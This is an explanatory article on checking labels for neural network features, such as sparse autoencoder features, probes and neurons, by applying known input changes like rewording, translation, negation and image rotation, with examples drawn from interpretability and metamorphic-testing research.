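# Testing interpretations of a model's internal features with known changes to the input

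## What is an internal feature, and how does it get its meaning?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Much of the work consists of picking out part of the network's internal state, called a feature, and giving it a meaning in ordinary words, such as "diseases and conditions" or "this statement is true". Researchers and auditors use these meanings to explain a model's answers, to watch for unwanted behaviour or to steer the model away from it. Because a meaning can be wrong, it needs to be checked. One way is to make a change to the input whose effect on the concept is already known, such as translating or negating a sentence, and see whether the feature responds as its meaning implies.

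### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In BERT, a language model from 2018, the list has 768 entries; in larger models it has thousands.

Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per entry. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. How far an activation lies along a direction is usually measured by the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For a toy activation of (2, 1, 0) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0), that gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A neuron, a single unit of the network, corresponds to a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, so the dot product is just the activation's entry in that place.

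Many neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction. If this is right, researchers need to label directions rather than neurons, and the difficulty is finding the right ones among infinitely many.

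### Probes: the concept comes first

One method starts from a concept and looks for a direction that matches it. The researcher collects inputs, marks each one as having or lacking some property, runs them through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. A small classifier, the probe, then learns to predict the marks from the activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which consists of a direction w and an offset b. Its score for an activation x is

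w · x + b

and a score above zero counts as a "yes". Training adjusts w and b to make the prediction error on the marked examples as small as possible. A text has many tokens and therefore many activations, so the probe also needs some rule for combining them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on probes for Google's Gemini models, uses the plainest rule as a baseline: compute w · x at every token and take the average.

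A probe's meaning comes entirely from the labels on its training examples, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the direction represents. But the classifier will use whatever separates the two groups of examples. If every text about disease in the training set came from a medical textbook, a probe for "disease" might be a probe for textbook prose, and its accuracy on more texts of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also states that high accuracy means a property can be decoded from the activations, but that probing alone does not show that the model depends on that property when it produces its output.

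### Sparse autoencoders: the direction comes first

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, without any marks on the inputs. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, an activation x becomes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength with which that feature is present, and b is a fixed offset. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and turns every negative result into zero. The second half, the decoder, adds the directions back up. Training minimises two quantities together, the squared difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty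 pushes most strengths to exactly zero. A feature with a strength above zero is "on", or "fires".

The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examines SAEs with 16,384 features per layer, of which only about 10 to 20 are typically on at once.

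There is decent evidence that the resulting features are easier to interpret than neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author scored a sample of both without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed "quite interpretable". But an SAE provides only numbered directions, so someone still has to work out what each one, such as feature 8424, represents.

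### How a feature gets its label

When there are millions of features, another language model nearly always writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and its SAE and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, highlighted the tokens on which the feature fired, and noted how strongly it fired. They then asked the open model Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the excerpts had in common, and used its description as the label. They estimate that this costs about $200 for a million features.

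The last step is to score the label. Another language model receives the label and a mixture of excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score.

Pipelines differ in which excerpts they show. Paulo and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, but the simplest choice is the texts that activate the feature most, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls MaxAct. The public directories have relied heavily on this strategy. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, lets anyone search more than 50 million features and other directions from models by Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others. For many of these, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page, the site showed the top activations to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked what the feature was about. One of its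 later recipes, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, gives the labelling model each top token with 24 tokens of text around it and requires a concise answer.

Feature 8424 in layer 40 of Google's Gemma-3-27B is one product of this process. Two labelling models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, both named it "diseases and conditions". Karne notes that a researcher or auditor often has only a short phrase like this to work from.

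### What the top examples leave out

Top-activating examples are a sensible place to start, but they are weak evidence for a label. The launch post *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* says the site lets users test a feature on their own text because such examples can mislead.

A feature can behave differently when it fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues studied one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the label is a good one. But that share fell from 98 percent where the feature fired strongly to 25 percent where it was barely on. Anyone who read only the top examples would have thought it detected Arabic almost perfectly. Bricken and colleagues reply that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. That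 is a reasonable defence of the label as a description of what the feature mainly does, but it helps less if someone wants to treat any firing as a sign that the concept is present.

The obvious remedy is to show the labelling model weaker examples as well, but Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's whole range were sometimes too broad to mean anything. They found that labels written from top examples were concise and specific but missed much of the range. Some recent work uses both kinds of examples. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling models read up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range.

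A worse gap is that excerpts chosen because a feature fired can never include a text about disease on which the "diseases" feature did not fire. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make this criticism of studies in which human raters check labels for image models. Raters typically see a neuron's top images and judge whether the label fits them, which doesn't test whether all the images that fit the label activate the neuron. The researchers prefer to measure the correlation between activation and concept across every input in the dataset. The expense probably put others off. They estimate that doing this exhaustively would cost about $600 for a single neuron and a single label, though their sampling methods make it far cheaper.

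A feature's label can be far from what activates it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual procedure by giving a label to a language model, having it write texts to fit, and measuring whether the feature activated. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's label referred to coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about HTML buttons produced an activation of zero. A narrower label, about the programming language Dart and its use in the Flutter toolkit, led to a text with an activation of 135.5, well above the maximum of 80.6 listed for that feature. This example was chosen to show the new method at its best, but Neuronpedia's default labels also did poorly on average. On the paper's measure of whether a label can guide a model to texts that activate the feature, they scored 21 and 28 percent at the two layers tested in that model. Labels written by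 GPT-5 scored 39 and 49 percent, so the low scores are partly due to the model that wrote the default labels.

### One neuron, three meanings

The top examples also depend on the collection of texts they come from. Paulo and colleagues saw a mild form of this. In one large SAE, 15 percent of the features never fired on their 10 million tokens, but only 1 percent never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. The classic demonstration predates the use of SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether single neurons in BERT's final layer had readable meanings. They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering set built on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence, and they used the activation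 at that marker to represent the whole sentence. Then they sorted the sentences by how strongly each activated a given neuron and read the ones at the top.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most followed a different pattern in each dataset, though the model was the same. On the Quora questions, the neuron looked like a detector of song titles, because its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering set, the top sentences all opened with a date and then reported an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

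To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top-activating sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, some were the top-activating sentences for one of 33 random directions, and 29 were drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets but only 14 percent of the randomly drawn sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, although nobody had any reason to think those directions meant anything. Evidently, almost any direction in BERT can be expected to have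 top examples that share a pattern, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, separate enough that a linear classifier can tell which corpus a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences from one corpus that lie farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. In another corpus, the sentences farthest along the same direction lie in a different part of the space. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributed, since some found them far more often than others.

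These results do not rule out directions with a stable meaning. The same study counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus. It held across all four corpora for only 1.9 percent, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The study tested neurons and random directions, so its numbers do not apply to SAE features, which were developed because neurons were so hard to interpret. But researchers also name SAE features after their top examples in one corpus, which is the practice the study criticises.

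The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. That would have exposed the problem with neuron 221, but Quora questions differ from novels in topic, grammar, length and tone, so when a pattern disappears between the two, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Changing one aspect of a sentence and keeping the rest the same gives a clearer comparison. It can also test the predictions that labels make. Karne observes that a label about content implicitly predicts that the feature will respond to this content however it is written, and shows that this prediction often fails in less common languages. If the "diseases and conditions" feature fires on an English sentence about infectious diseases, and its label is right, what should it do when someone rewords the sentence, translates it, or removes the diseases and keeps everything else?

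## What should a correct interpretation predict when the input changes?

If the label "diseases and conditions" is right, the feature should stay on when someone rewords or translates the sentence about infectious diseases, and turn off when they remove the diseases. The same change can preserve one concept and alter another, so each prediction applies only to a particular pair of change and label. A researcher can often make the prediction without knowing whether the concept is present.

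### From a label to a prediction

Write f(x) for the feature's value on an input x, which could be the strength of an SAE feature or the score of a probe. Write c(x) for the concept, for instance 1 if a text mentions a disease and 0 if it doesn't. Taken strictly, a label claims that the feature's value depends on the input only through the concept:

f(x) = g(c(x))

Here g is some rule, such as "on when c is 1, off when c is 0". Now take a transformation T that changes the concept in a known way, so that c(T(x)) = t(c(x)). If T is translation, t leaves the concept as it was. If T is negation and the concept is truth, t swaps true and false. Putting the two equations together gives

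f(T(x)) = g(t(c(x)))

If different values of c produce different values of f, a researcher who assumes the label is right can infer c(x) from f(x), then use it to predict f(T(x)). Suppose a truth probe scores "The town hall in Vienna is taller than the one in Munich" at +3. A researcher who doesn't know which building is taller can't tell whether that score is right, but does know that the sentence and its negation can't both be true. If the probe tracks truth, the negation must therefore score below zero.

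Few people mean their labels this strictly. A "diseases" feature might activate more strongly on "cholera" than on "a cold", and nobody would call the label wrong. Researchers therefore usually test a weaker claim, about whether the feature is on or off, or whether a probe's score is positive or negative. But a label still has to rule something out. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticized the field for relying on intuition and rarely stating hypotheses that evidence could refute. One of their two main examples was visualizing what activates a single neuron.

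The predictions come in three kinds. One is invariance, which means the feature's response f stays the same when a change T to the input x leaves the concept unchanged, so f(T(x)) = f(x).

Equivariance means that when a change T to the input changes the concept, the response changes to match. If someone turns a picture by 30 degrees, a feature for edge orientation should also shift by 30 degrees. The simplest case is negation, which should reverse the response. A strict version would require a truth probe's score to change sign but keep the same size. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth directions without labeled examples, builds a similar requirement into its training. An SAE feature can't have a negative strength, so one for true statements would fall to zero when a true statement is negated.

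Selectivity means that the feature stays off when the concept is absent, even if T adds words that usually accompany the concept. Mathematically, this is invariance for a feature that is off to begin with, but the two need separate tests because a feature that fires on every text would pass every invariance test, and one that never fires would pass every selectivity test.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses such conditions to define a genuine "reasoning" feature. The feature must fire much more on text that contains reasoning than on text that doesn't. It must not fire on text without reasoning merely because it contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider". It must also stay stable when a paraphrase changes the style but keeps the logic.

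Selectivity tests are especially useful when two labels fit the existing data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the Spanish masculine article "el". In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. The choice matters because if "doctor" is the correct label, the model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a male plumber would help distinguish the labels, but more sentences about male doctors would not.

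### One sentence, three labels

The sentence "Cholera killed thousands of people in Paris in 1832" mentions a disease, mentions Paris, and is true, so features with any of the three labels should respond to it. The table lists what each label predicts after a change. The last row starts from a different text, in which the concept is absent.

| Change | "Diseases" | "Paris" | "True statement" |
|---|---|---|---|
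| Reword: "In 1832, thousands of people in Paris died of cholera" | stays on | stays on | stays positive |
| Translate into Italian: "Il colera uccise migliaia di persone a Parigi nel 1832" | stays on | stays on | stays positive |
| Swap the city: "London" for "Paris" | stays on | goes off | depends on the new city |
| Swap the cause: "An earthquake" for "Cholera" | goes off | stays on | turns negative |
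| Negate: "Cholera did not kill thousands of people in Paris in 1832" | stays on | stays on | turns negative |
| Insert cue words where the concept is absent | stays off after "doctor" or "hospital" | stays off after "croissant" or "boulevard" | stays negative after "It is a fact that" |

Rewording and translation can show that a label is wrong, but they can't distinguish these three labels, because all three predict the same result. Negation separates "true statement" from the other two. If a supposed "Paris" feature stopped activating whenever a sentence about Paris was negated, it would be responding to something narrower than the city.

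Some of these predictions take more work to test than others. Swapping the city is an easy test of "Paris", but using it to test "true statement" requires looking up what happened in the new city. The sentence stays true for London, which also lost thousands of people to cholera that year, and becomes false for Canberra, which didn't exist. Negation requires no such research. For translation, Italian is a stricter test than French, because Italian changes the name to "Parigi", while French keeps the spelling "Paris" and would let a feature that merely detected those five letters pass.

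The label can also be vague. "Diseases" might mean that a text mentions a disease or that somebody in it is ill. For "Nobody in the village had cholera", the feature should be on under the first reading and off under the second. The tester needs to choose a reading before looking at the activations, or either result will seem to confirm the label.

### Measuring how often the predictions fail

The basic measure for invariance is the miss rate. Karne computes it over cases in which the feature has already fired on a sentence:

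miss rate = cases where the feature is off for T(x) ÷ all cases tested

For selectivity, the corresponding measure is the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = inputs without the concept on which the feature fires ÷ all inputs without the concept

Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate is enough by itself to test a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". The label "dog" has a miss rate of zero because the neuron fires on every dog, but the false alarm on the cat shows that the label is too narrow. The label "animal" produces no false alarms because every picture shows an animal, but it has a miss rate of 50 percent. Only "pet" has no errors of either kind. The researchers also tested 18 ways of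 scoring labels by checking whether the score dropped when they randomly deleted half of the marks showing where a concept was present, or added extra ones. Only five passed, and scores based on a single kind of error were among those that failed.

On-off counts ignore changes in strength. If an activation falls from 40 to 4, the feature is still on. Ma and colleagues measure the size of the shift with Cohen's d, a standard statistic:

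d = (mean activation after the change − mean activation before) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much activations vary within the two groups combined. If the mean rises from 2 to 5 and the pooled standard deviation is 4, d is 0.75. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Reversal has to be checked pair by pair, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average. If half the sentences in a negation test are true and half are false, a perfect truth probe will show a mean shift of about zero, since negation lowers its score on the true sentences and raises it on the false ones.

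The threshold for counting a feature as "on" also matters, and papers set it differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Karne counts any activation above zero. When Ma and colleagues had a language model search for counterexamples, they accepted a false alarm only if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a miss only if it fell below 5 percent of that maximum. A paraphrase that cut the activation to a tenth of the maximum wouldn't count as a miss under either rule.

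Any real feature will sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change under test, so the raw rates need a baseline. Karne uses the miss rate for paraphrases within English as a floor. Subtracting that floor from the miss rate for a translation gives a better estimate of the effect of changing the language. Karne's dataset also pairs each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and of almost the same length, which helps show how much of a response is due to chance.

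A test that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this problem when testing scores that estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a model's judgement of sentiment. It takes sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deletes that word, keeping everything else identical. Deleting a positive word should make the model's judgement less positive. If the test can't detect even this effect, a null result elsewhere is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

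### An invented example with 100 sentences

Suppose a feature is labeled "diseases", and the tester takes this to mean "mentions a disease". The tester collects 100 English sentences that name a disease and on which the feature fires, then changes each sentence in four ways. To test selectivity, they replace the disease but leave the medical setting, so that "The doctor wrote a book about malaria" becomes "The doctor wrote a book about gardening". They also collect 100 unrelated sentences with no medical content, in English and again in Finnish. All the numbers are invented.

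| Change | Prediction | Errors in 100 | Baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword in English | stays on | 8 off | none | none |
| Negate | stays on | 9 off | 8 (rewording) | 1 point |
| Translate into Finnish | stays on | 30 off | 8 (rewording) | 22 points |
| Replace the disease | goes off | 35 on | 2 (unrelated English sentences) | 33 points |

Negation causes one more miss than rewording does, which is no reason to doubt the label, but translation causes many more. The same sentences appear in the rewording and translation tests, so the tester can compare the results sentence by sentence. Suppose the feature misses 5 sentences under both changes, 3 only after rewording and 25 only after translation. The miss rate is then 22 percentage points higher after translation, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 31, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the feature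 fires on 70 of the translated sentences and on only 2 of the unrelated Finnish ones, so it clearly still responds to something about disease in Finnish, just less reliably.

Before concluding that the feature is at fault, the tester should read the 30 translations it missed. If 4 of them are bad translations that omit the disease, excluding them leaves 26 misses in 96 sentences, or 27 percent, which is close to the original 30 percent.

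The bigger problem is the 35 false alarms, where the feature stays on although no disease is left in the sentence. The label "diseases" is wrong, though not far off, and "medical topics, mostly in English" fits the results better. But the tester chose this new label to fit the same counts, so the tester needs to check it on new sentences before anyone relies on it.

### Where the idea comes from

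Software engineers developed this way of testing for programs whose answers they couldn't check. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the route it returns is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a tester can swap the endpoints and compare the results. The distance must also equal the sum of the distances to and from any stop along the route. They plant a bug in such a program and show that a combination of these extra queries can expose it.

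Swapping the start and destination would prove nothing in a network of one-way streets, because the distances in the two directions can differ. The tester has to understand the problem well enough to tell which changes preserve the answer, just as someone testing a feature has to know which changes preserve the concept.

The terminology has since become standard. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition on the outputs for several related inputs. The original is called the source input, and the changed version is called the follow-up input. If the outputs violate the relation, something is wrong, even if nobody knows which output is incorrect. The survey covers 93 studies that combine this kind of testing with language models, most from the last few years.

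In the largest experiment with this method on language, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*) collected 191 relations from the literature, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated the relation in 18 percent of tests, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent.

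Two of their findings carry over to tests of features. First, in about 27 percent of the tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. A model can be wrong in the same way twice, so passing is much weaker evidence than it might seem. Second, when the researchers read more than 900 of the violations, only 62 percent were real faults. The most common cause of the rest was a change that altered the text too much or too little. For example, one change that was supposed to preserve a question's meaning misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". In mathematics, a tester can replace x by −x and be certain that the square stays the same, but testers often know only the probable effect of changing a text, so someone should read a sample of the changed texts.

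### CheckList and the behaviour of whole models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted metamorphic tests to language models under the name CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's answer, while a directional test changes it in a way that should shift the answer in a particular direction. Neither test needs texts with known correct answers, so testers can run both on unlabelled text such as tweets.

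The researchers tested commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with versions of two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Changing the place name in a tweet about an airline shouldn't affect its sentiment, but it changed the prediction of Google's model in 20.8 percent of cases and Microsoft's in 7 percent. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made Google's model rate the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6 percent of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8 percent.

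Their tests on pairs of questions show how one edit can lead to opposite predictions. The model had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. If a tester replaces a person's name in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If they replace it in only one, the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT failed the first test in 11.8 percent of cases and the second in 35.1 percent, although its accuracy on the standard benchmark was 91.1 percent.

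For sentiment, CheckList tested negation using sentences whose correct answers the researchers already knew, without invariance or directional tests. One likely reason is that negation has no single effect on sentiment. It can turn praise into a complaint, but "This aircraft is not private" is as neutral as the sentence without "not". BERT got negated neutral sentences of this kind wrong 98.4 percent of the time. A proper negation always reverses a statement's truth value, which makes truth an unusually good concept to test this way.

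CheckList tests only a model's final answers. The same tests work on a feature, because a feature also takes in a text and returns a number. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) extends the idea to methods that rate how important each part of an input is. It changes the inputs and checks whether the model's predictions shift as the ratings imply.

### Explanations as claims about every string

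*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is an important early study of this kind on a language model's internals. A group at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that, for every possible string of text, the neuron fires if and only if the string fits the explanation. This claim can fail through misses, which the paper calls Type I errors, or through false alarms, which it calls Type II errors.

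They picked 300 neurons at random from the 1,700 or so whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6 percent. To look for misses, they used GPT-3.5 to generate 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and a sentence containing each one. To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those strings fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and judged more than 95 percent of them valid.

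On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the strings that fit their explanations (the paper calls this precision), which is a miss rate of 36 percent. Only 50 percent of the strings that made them fire fit the explanations (recall). Subtracting recall from 100 percent does not give the false-alarm rate defined earlier, which is a share of all texts without the concept, not of the neuron's firings. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information, but the neurons were far from firing if and only if a string fit.

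These explanations could do so badly despite such high scores because the original scoring method can easily miss that an explanation is too broad. It measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from the explanation on ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001", the explanation is half wrong, but this affects the score only if one of the random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5 percent. When test sentences are instead written to fit the explanation, some will contain "2001".

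Some of the errors show up when the input is changed in a known way. One neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron fired about as strongly on the sentences with the opposite adjective, so it seems to have responded to the size of a change in general. Another neuron, supposedly for days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with false alarms by hand, and at least 6 had false alarms on antonyms. In most of the others, the neuron fired on something unrelated to its explanation.

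The study also tested whether the model used these neurons. For a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had when the year in the prompt was 2000, and checked whether the model then answered 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen based on their explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random.

GPT-2 XL is an old model, and single neurons are harder to interpret than SAE features, so the error rates are weak evidence about current labels. The method is still relevant, as is the paper's criticism of explanations in ordinary language. More than 30 percent of the explanations in the original dataset contained the words "related to". An explanation like "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both, and the miss rate depends on which of these the tester puts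 in the sentences. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their test sets and suggested that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English for explanations.

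## What do image models show, where the change can be exact?

Some changes to a digital image are exact because the image is a grid of numbers, whereas rewording a sentence can alter its meaning. A quarter turn rearranges the pixels without changing their values, and three more restore the original. Mirror flips are also exact. Translation (shifting the image sideways or up and down) by a whole number of pixels is exact except for the pixels that fall off the edge. Scaling and rotation by other angles are only approximate, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and software has to estimate their values from neighbouring pixels.

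Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, checked whether this blurring could distort a test. They compared raw images with rotated copies, without a network, on a scale where 0 means that rotation preserved the pattern of similarities among the images. Quarter turns scored exactly 0 and other angles about 0.0001. When they rotated the input to networks, the score peaked between 0.04 and 0.51, depending on the network, which is far too high for blurring to explain. But they also show that the score is not very sensitive to blurring, so quarter turns are still the safest choice.

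### What an "edge" label predicts

An edge detector can be as simple as a 3 × 3 grid of weights. One standard filter, Sobel-X, has −1, 0, 1 in its top and bottom rows and −2, 0, 2 in the middle. It measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left. Another, the Laplacian, adds up the four neighbours of the central pixel and subtracts four times the centre. Take a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright right-hand column (1), and turn it:

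| Turn | Sobel-X | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 180° | −4 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | 1 |

If the label is "vertical edge, brighter on the right", the response should vanish after a quarter turn of the picture and change sign after a half turn, as it does for Sobel-X. If the label is "edge in any direction", the response should stay the same after either turn, and only the Laplacian passes this test. Shifting the picture should move either response to the edge's new position. Enlarging it should make little difference, since a straight edge stays straight.

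If a feature is labeled "curve at this angle", its response should fade as the picture rotates and return only after a full turn. Enlarging a curve also flattens it, so the label needs to specify which sizes it covers.

A wrong prediction can make a good feature look bad. In one test by Schlesinger and colleagues, an older measure relied on the prediction that the response would stay constant under rotation. It gave an error of 1.00 to a network whose design guarantees equivariance and 0.25 to an untrained network. The untrained network hardly reacted to its input, so rotating the input changed its response little.

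### Measuring whole layers

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, devised an early test for individual units. They set each unit's threshold so that it fired on about 1 percent of random images, found inputs that activated it almost maximally, and transformed those inputs. The score was

invariance = share of transformed inputs on which the unit fires ÷ share of random inputs on which it fires

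Dividing by the second share stops a unit that is always on from getting a high score. With the threshold at 1 percent, the highest possible score is about 100.

They used computer-generated stripes, which they could shift or turn precisely, and natural videos, in which they followed the same patch of the picture for a few frames. In a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, the score for shifted stripes rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second. For videos of objects rotating in depth, it rose only from 10.7 to 19.3, so second-layer units fired on about a fifth of the frames. Adding layers helped much less in networks without built-in convolution. The results for stripes and videos agreed well for translation but not for rotation. The researchers attributed the disagreement to turning the camera by hand, which added other small movements.

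This score measures tolerance, and more tolerance isn't always better. A unit that detects vertical edges should score badly when the stripes are rotated. The test also starts from a unit's strongest inputs, so, like labels written from top examples, it can miss what else the unit responds to.

A response that changes can still change in an orderly way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a map M that turns the features of an image into the features of its transformed copy:

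features of the transformed image ≈ M × features of the original

The existence of a map from a picture's features to those of the rotated picture proves little. If the features preserve everything in the picture, one can always reconstruct the picture, rotate it and compute the features again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required the map to be simple, essentially linear, and to work for every image.

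They tested it on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. They rotated the input, used a learned map to undo the rotation at one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet normally misclassified 43 percent of images, and 75 percent after a quarter turn. The table shows how much the map reduced the added errors at each layer, and how many channels (a channel is one filter's responses across the whole picture) were roughly invariant without the map.

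| Layer | Error after a quarter turn, with the map | Channels invariant to a left-right flip | Channels invariant to a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| 5 | 53% | nearly 100% | 22% |

The early layers respond to rotation simply and predictably, and the later layers somewhat less so. The difference between flips and rotations probably reflects the training photographs, in which dogs may face left or right but are rarely turned on end. Schlesinger and colleagues likewise found that training on rotated images usually made a network's last layer more equivariant, though not when the task was to add colour to pictures.

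Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that if a whole network is equivariant, some choice of its parameters makes every layer equivariant too, without changing the function it computes. The proof assumes that the network's function largely determines its parameters. The result is less useful for a network like AlexNet, whose output is far from invariant to a quarter turn.

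### Curves at every angle

A map for a whole layer can be accurate even if every label in that layer is wrong. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested the labels themselves. They claimed that ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, each detect curves at one orientation. The top images for one of these, neuron 379, included many clocks, so a labeller might easily have named it "clocks".

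The researchers took natural images that activated one of the ten neurons, rotated them, and recorded how all ten responded. Plotting response against angle gives a tuning curve, a tool from neuroscience. Each neuron's curve was bell-shaped, centered on the angle that activated it most, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose.

They then drew their own curves so they could vary angle and curvature separately and leave out everything else, including clocks. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The colour of the curve made little difference, and the neurons responded to curves of many different sizes.

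The neurons even responded somewhat to straight edges, which suggests another label, "anything with the right orientation". To test it, the researchers drew corners. A neuron responded weakly when one arm of the corner lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. Its peak response rose at every step as they rounded the corner into an arc. This is good evidence for "curve" over the other label, though they tried only one family of alternative shapes.

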